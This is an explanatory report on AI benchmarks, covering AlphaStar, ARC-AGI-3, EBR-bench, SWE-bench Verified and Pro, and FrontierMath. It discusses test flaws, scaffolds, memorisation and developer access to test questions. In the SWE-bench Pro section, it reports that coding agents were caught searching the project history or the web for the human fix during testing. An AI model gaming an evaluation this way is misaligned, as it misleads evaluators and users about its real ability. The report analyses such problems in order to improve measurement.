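The system then improved by reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against other versions of itself. In simple self-play, a system can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall. DeepMind gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a system that favours rock will learn to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The usual remedy is to play against a mixture of all past versions, but in StarCraft II this did not produce strong players either.

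DeepMind's solution was a league of competing agents. The main agents tried to beat every opponent, while others, called exploiters, looked for flaws in the main agents so that the main agents could learn to fix them. DeepMind also kept steering the agents towards human strategies during training so that the agents would not forget them. The October version used a separate neural network for each race.

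For the matches against the professionals, DeepMind picked the strongest agents from an earlier league. Some of these agents had played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, or about ten million games at ten minutes each. TLO and MaNa faced a different agent in each of their eleven games, so they had little chance to learn how any one agent played.

### Did AlphaStar win by being faster?

DeepMind said in January that AlphaStar played at about human speed. The usual measure of speed in StarCraft is actions per minute (APM), by which AlphaStar looked slower than its opponent. In the second game against MaNa, it averaged 180 APM, compared with his 270. In its fastest five seconds it reached 495 APM, compared with 615 in his.

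Korzekwa checked what the two players were doing at those moments. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them any orders, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, while moving units into position, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and using special abilities.

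An average over the whole game is a poor measure of fairness, because many human actions achieve nothing. Korzekwa raised his own average from 50 to 130 APM by adding useless clicks, and did about as well as before against the game's built-in opponent.

Even real commands differ in difficulty. The top player Serral once kept up 600 actions per minute for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to repeat one order. Sending dozens of units to different places takes a separate, accurate click for each one.

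Korzekwa therefore compared the fastest five-second bursts during combat, using 15 replays of games between professionals and AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa.

| Five-second bursts | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, outside combat | often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, in combat | mostly 200 to 350 |
| Fastest combat burst he could confidently credit to a person | at most 400 to 450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
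| Lowest combat peak in an AlphaStar win over MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six of those. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had substantially influenced the match and, with less confidence, that speed was probably the main reason it won. He judged by eye which bursts counted as combat, he was not an expert player, and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. These limitations could affect the figures, but the gap between AlphaStar and the professionals is large.

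APM also doesn't measure precision. AlphaStar sent its commands directly to the game as coordinates and unit numbers, so it could never miss with the mouse or press the wrong key. In the ten secret games, it could also see every visible part of the map at once. A person has to move the camera to look at a second battle, which takes time and attention.

MaNa's win in a single live game can't show how much the camera mattered, because there are other possible explanations. The new agent had had only half as much training as the agents that beat him, and during training, agents with that little practice had lost to the fully trained ones 94% of the time. MaNa had also found a way to harass the agent that it handled badly, and the earlier agents may have had the same flaw.

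One reader replied to Korzekwa that speed is part of the skill, because every click in StarCraft is a decision. To save wounded units in a battle, for example, a player must notice which ones are in danger before ordering them back, so nobody can measure a person's hand speed in the game separately from their thinking. On this view, no speed limit can be perfectly fair, but researchers can set one slightly below human speed. If the AI still wins, it must have made better decisions.

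DeepMind's October version came closer to this. The cap of 22 actions per five seconds sounds strict, but one of these actions could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so in principle AlphaStar could still have reached 792 APM:

22 × 12 × 3 = 792

In practice AlphaStar seems to have been much slower. The fastest bursts Korzekwa saw in the suspected AlphaStar games were about 380 APM, and they were not in combat. DeepMind lists no limit on precision. TLO, who had helped set the limits and so was not an independent judge, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

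### Buying skill with practice

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that winning at a game is weak evidence of general ability. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by its designers, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. The skill then reflects how much data and knowledge the developer supplied, and may not carry over to other tasks. His argument would apply to AlphaStar even if it had won with no advantage in speed.

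Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, his formula has this shape, averaged over many tasks:

intelligence ≈ (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has practised. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same rank, but one needed ten years of practice and the other needed 200, the faster learner scores much higher.

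AlphaStar does badly on this measure. It started from a large set of human games and then practised for longer than any person could live, while MaNa found a winning plan against an unfamiliar agent within one game. Its skill was also narrow. It used separate networks to play Protoss, Terran and Zerg, and none of them could play chess or answer a question in English, because they could only issue StarCraft commands. DeepMind would have had to train a new system to play a different game.

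Even within StarCraft, AlphaStar made mistakes that strong human players almost never make. The suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes put up buildings that trapped their own army inside the base, or kept to a plan that was clearly failing. A person at that rank can be expected to have basic good sense about the game, but the rank did not guarantee it for AlphaStar. An exam score can likewise mean different things for a model and a student.

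Chollet's argument matters less to someone who only wants the task done. A company that needs a system to route delivery vans will not mind if the system trained for 200 simulated years. The argument applies when people treat a win as a sign of what AI will be able to do next.

AlphaStar showed that the same broad approach of imitation followed by competition could work despite hidden information, an enormous number of possible actions and a long wait for the result. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of human players, so the rise to 99.8% roughly measures what the later training added. DeepMind expected the method to work in many other areas, but the matches did not test that.

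Korzekwa concluded that either AI could now plan ahead, balance priorities and develop working tactics, or StarCraft II did not require a high level of these abilities, though it had seemed to.

By 2026, a general-purpose model could finish a complicated game without special training for it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a Google model defeated the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in the building and survival game Minecraft. The copies received only that goal. They divided the work and wrote 2,783 small programs to control their characters. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and the characters died 605 times.

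The Minecraft result is much better evidence of general ability than AlphaStar's wins, since the same model can write software or answer questions. It is weaker evidence of learning from scratch, because people have written a great deal about Minecraft online and the model's training data probably included how to reach the dragon. The agents also played on Easy and acted through a software library for Minecraft bots instead of a mouse and keyboard.

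### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

One way to test learning is with games the system has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize that Chollet co-founded, is a set of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that everyone shares.

The scoring follows Chollet's idea. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, and an AI system that needs more actions counts as less efficient than the baseline. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that the leading models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, compared with 100% for humans.

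The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the record on 24 July as 30.2%. The other scores here come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% |
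| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

The size of the September jump depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the strongest version of GPT-6 with two scaffolds. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. With a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, which matches the GPT-6 figure in the table.

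ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The score on the standard scaffold lets readers compare models on equal terms. The other score shows what a model can do with the memory tools its developer designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it.

With OpenAI's scaffold, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

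This answers part of Chollet's objection. Unlike AlphaStar, GPT-6 Astra did not need millions of attempts at each game. But counting actions measures only the experience a system gets inside the game. It leaves out the model's vast training beforehand, which Chollet's formula would also count. People bring a lifetime of experience too, so it is hard to say which side starts with the advantage.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The leading models have now saturated the benchmark, though it still separates them from other models. A DeepSeek model from October scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses static puzzles, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

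### EBR-bench: learning from practice

Epoch AI tests a slower kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a long card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose this game because little has been written about it, so models are unlikely to have learned good strategies in training. The game also requires little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not hold a model back.

In the benchmark, called EBR-bench, a model plays the opening of the game ten times. A practised person needs two to four hours for each playthrough. The model can take notes, and it is told that only the last two playthroughs count. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of those two.

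Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the leading models learned almost nothing, even over 30 playthroughs. They kept making the same tactical mistakes. Taking damage uses up the player's cards and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of damage per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 points per round and got fewer than eight rounds. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score.

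Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed long enough to count. The best of them got all 21 objectives. In September, GPT-6 Astra began to match that. According to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card.

The best human player had used the same card, and the rules allowed it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the benchmark was meant to measure. AlphaStar's bursts of speed had raised the same problem. Players can win a game with methods that have little to do with the ability researchers are interested in, and researchers often discover such a method only when a system uses it.

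To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and no practice, and subtracts that score from the model's score with ten playthroughs. In October it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, while other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

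The comparison with people is approximate. Nobody can erase a person's memory and start again, so Epoch AI compares each person's first two playthroughs with their last two. People knew the early playthroughs would not count and may not have tried as hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

The models' scores may also be too low. Generality Labs, a company that Epoch AI paid to audit EBR-bench, praised it as a game but thought that the setup limited the models' learning. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software summarises the rest. Changing when the software did this raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Epoch AI accepted that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models can learn, but it wanted to measure how they perform without elaborate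 help.

### Famous games and secret ones

An obscure game is a useful benchmark only while developers don't train models to play it. In July, Epoch AI thought that training aimed at Earthborne Rangers could plausibly raise scores, and a company could try this now that the benchmark is public.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out with a famous game, but the game can still show progress if it has enough difficulty levels. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports on a benchmark based on two popular card games. Within months, leading models went from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games on the easiest setting, but they won at most 20% on the hardest.

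Epoch AI has also tried keeping a game secret. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. To create the puzzles, a program plays random games and keeps positions that have only one best move. Epoch AI does not name the game or publish the instructions, examples or records of play, so companies can't easily prepare for it.

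Epoch AI says that models have improved at these puzzles and thinks developers probably didn't train them on the game. If so, the improvement came from more general reasoning. Outsiders mostly have to trust Epoch AI on this, since they can't inspect the puzzles or judge how closely the game resembles one that models already know.

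## Public coding tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The best-known coding benchmarks are public. Anyone can download the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and find the human solutions online. For about two years, AI companies used this benchmark as standard evidence that a new model was better at programming. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

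### How a bug report becomes a task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug in an open-source program can report it there by filing an issue. A contributor may then write a fix and submit it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. Careful contributors include tests, short programs that check whether the fix works.

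Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each contributor's tests on the code before and after the fix and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

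The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The rest, typically about fifty, pass both before and after the human fix, so if one fails, the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tasks were very hard for 2023 models. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed about 33 of them. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, solved 1.96%.

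Running tests grades code consistently, but the contributors wrote these tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for every other correct fix.

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, an ability it considers potentially dangerous. It worried that impossible tasks made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that a setting called "copy" did nothing. To pass, a solution had to display a warning in the exact words the maintainers later agreed on, in a discussion the model could not see.

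OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the harshest rating, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

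About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

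### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for an excellent programmer.

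| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Test too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A test is too narrow if it requires a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show more information about data types. The human fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

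A test is too wide if it checks for work that the task description didn't request. In one task from the algebra library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them, and these were more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

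That is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, examined 40 of them closely and judged 14 invalid. They extrapolated the rest of their estimate, whereas OpenAI's reviewers examined all 138 of their tasks.

### A ceiling of 83.6%

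The audit makes it possible to work out how high an honest score could go:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks

82 / 500 = 16.4%

100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

A model that solved every sound task, without having memorized answers or made lucky guesses, would score about 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming ability could add less than three points. The ceiling is approximate because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of the 82 may be very hard rather than impossible.

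A score below the ceiling can also include points from flawed tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Later models scored far above 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, with six other models at 95% or more. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Its score also exceeds the ceiling of 90 to 95% implied by Brand and Denain's smaller estimate.

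The same calculation for the other 418 tasks shows that Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 403 of them, or 96%. Brand and Denain had said in advance that scores near the top would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects by themselves. They also described the limits of such scores. About 90% of the tasks take an experienced engineer under an hour, nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and few require designing anything new.

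Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because it is saturated, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

### Remembering the fix

A model can pass a test that requires a name missing from the task description if it remembers the name. One Django task requires a new setting called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

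To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task in the benchmark: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model remembered. Another model rated how much each answer revealed. For the worst cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

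All three models could reproduce details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of a description and supplied the exact condition that the human fix had added, along with where it belonged.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the part of the program that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash saw only a task's identification code, and gave details of the description and the new code, including the line numbers.

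These examples are hard to explain unless the models saw the tasks in training. They don't show how many points the models gained from memory, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it gives no figure for the effect.

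OpenAI warned of contamination when it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024. An earlier check had seemed reassuring because Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on fixes from before and after the start of 2023. But the best model solved only about 5% of tasks even when given the right files, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained.

Familiarity with Django helps anyone who works on it, and a company that uses Django may benefit from a model that knows the project's history. But most software engineers work on private code that no model has seen. Brand and Denain point out that the same kind of bug may be harder to fix there.

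### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks |
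| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | Tasks hidden, results published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Hidden, for later checks on the public set |

The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects' code. The tasks are also larger, and the human fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files.

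Scale AI tried to prevent the problem in the pylint example by adding a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, which shows that hidden tests can often fail a model for reasons other than bad programming.

Scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Decoder reported that the 80.3% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The comparison exaggerates the progress because the 23.3% is GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting, with a spending limit of $2 per task. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues, which mention only a limit of 50 turns. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points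 instead of 57.

The scaffold can also change which model scores higher. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran both models with the same plain scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says GPT models consistently did better with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

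### What a score of 80.3% implies

In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

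If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70% from sound tasks, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 10.3 points from broken ones. The real figure is probably larger, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it earned 63 points from sound tasks and 17.3 from broken ones, which means it passed more than half of the broken tasks.

| Estimate of broken tasks | Highest score on sound tasks alone | Least that 80.3% owes to broken tasks |
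|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (AI agents and a researcher) | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
| About 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 70% | 10.3 points |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

The gap has since grown. Morph, which sells AI coding tools, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI's estimate is right, about 20 of those points come from broken tasks.

A model can pass some broken tasks without cheating. Some tasks are broken because their tests reject good solutions, but others are broken because their tests are weak enough to accept an incomplete fix, and a proper fix passes those too. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling based on the engineers' estimate from 65.9% to 75.3%, still five points below 80.3%.

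Those five points need some other explanation. The model may have guessed a missing requirement from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have been too strict about what counts as broken. The model may also have memorised solutions, though the evidence for this is weaker than on SWE-bench Verified. In February, OpenAI found only rare and milder contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April noted that AI labs had seen evidence of memorisation on this benchmark.

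A model may also find the answer during the test. In some versions of the benchmark, the project's change history includes the human fix. CAIS caught agents searching the history or looking for the repaired code online. It now hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around the test.

### OpenAI's interest and the outside checks

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro. When Claude Fable 5 was released, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5, had scored 58.6%, far behind Anthropic's 80.3%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit appeared as OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company might look harder for faults in a test when it is behind.

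Outsiders had found similar faults before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, an independent reviewer warned that it was much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer had gone through 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks with help from Claude. One of them, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests still supply an email address, so they never check the main request. In a task from a program called Flipt, the tests contain a bug. They require "is not one of" to give the same answer as "is one of", so a correct solution fails.

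That reviewer found weak tests to be the most common problem, but they were the main fault in only about a quarter of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected. The difference may come from OpenAI's filter, which relied partly on records of failed attempts and so would catch overly strict tests more easily than weak ones, which cause few failures. Another outside reviewer checked the whole public set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's result is similar when weak tests are excluded, at about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'.

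Datacurve, a company that promotes a rival benchmark and so has an interest in the result, did a third check. It ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. According to VentureBeat, the tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

These people could do this work because Scale AI had published the tasks, but they could not do the same for the commercial set. Morph reports that the best scores in Scale AI's own standardised runs are 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones, both from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The gap could be due to memorised public code, or to harder tasks or more faulty tests in the commercial set, and outsiders cannot tell which.

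OpenAI's audit is also only partly checkable. OpenAI published the totals but did not say which tasks it considers broken, although in 2024 it released its reviewers' ratings for SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the faults found and a second score on the cleaner tasks. If OpenAI published its label for each task, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could calculate that second score.

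OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch. It has praised GDPval, its own test based on paid work, for using privately written tasks. Private tasks are harder to memorise, but if Scale AI had kept the NodeBB and Flipt tasks private, the reviewer could not have found the faults in the tasks' tests.

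## Hidden questions: FrontierMath and the limits of secrecy

Models can memorise published answers, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. The best-known attempt is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. It now has 338 problems, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of them. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can see most of it.

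### How the test works

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how Epoch AI developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including Fields Medal winners. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix, and that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problem.

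This format makes marking quick and consistent. But the computer checks only the answer, so a model can earn the mark with an argument that a mathematician would reject.

During the test, a model can reason at length and run programs in Python. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens on each problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

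The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work and Tier 3 to exploratory research early in a doctorate. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project, then reduced the result to a question with a checkable answer.

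### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not mention this when it announced the benchmark. The funding became public in December 2024, on the day OpenAI presented its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

An Epoch AI contractor complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

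Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them.

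Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch AI co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One reader urged him to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

Besiroglu also pointed to the holdout set, which would let Epoch AI check results independently. But bruce noted in *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this set did not exist yet. Epoch AI confirmed in reply that it was still finalising the 50 problems, so it could not have used them to check o3's 25% score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI ran that test on 180 FrontierMath problems with its own methods, without Epoch AI's involvement.

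A developer with access to the questions can benefit without training on them. It can see which kinds of mathematics the test covers and train its model in those areas, or choose between versions of a model by their scores on the test. OpenAI's competitors did not have these opportunities.

### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it could see?

Epoch AI later held back more than it had first promised to. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI could see, other than the published problems, by the time of that model.

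| | Problems | Problems OpenAI can see | Solutions OpenAI can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

This allows a simple check. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it could see, the models should have done better on those problems than on the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score where it does not |
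|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on the held-out ones, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The earlier GPT-5 Pro fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had never received five of the eight problems the model solved. But the held-out problems may be easier, as these scores suggest, and that could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI could see.

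The Tiers 1–3 result points the other way, but Epoch AI found it was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more nearly a fifth of the time. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have worked out the answers itself. Tier 4 is the better test because OpenAI received neither the held-out problems nor their solutions.

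### From 5% to 97.6%

When Tier 4 came out, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, the best model solved nearly all the problems. The table gives some of the scores from this period. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, so earlier and later scores are not directly comparable.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
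|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | revised |

The jump from 38% to 88% reflects both a better model and a better test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the revision raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same.

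Some of the progress also came from letting models work longer. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The revised Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems. If the score covers all of them, the model solved 40, which is 97.6% before rounding, and so missed at most one held-out problem. Seeing the solutions to the other problems in training could not explain its success on the held-out ones.

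GPT-6 Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, had seen earlier models solve two of his other problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. This time, henry reports, Pantone found the model's solution quite close to his own.

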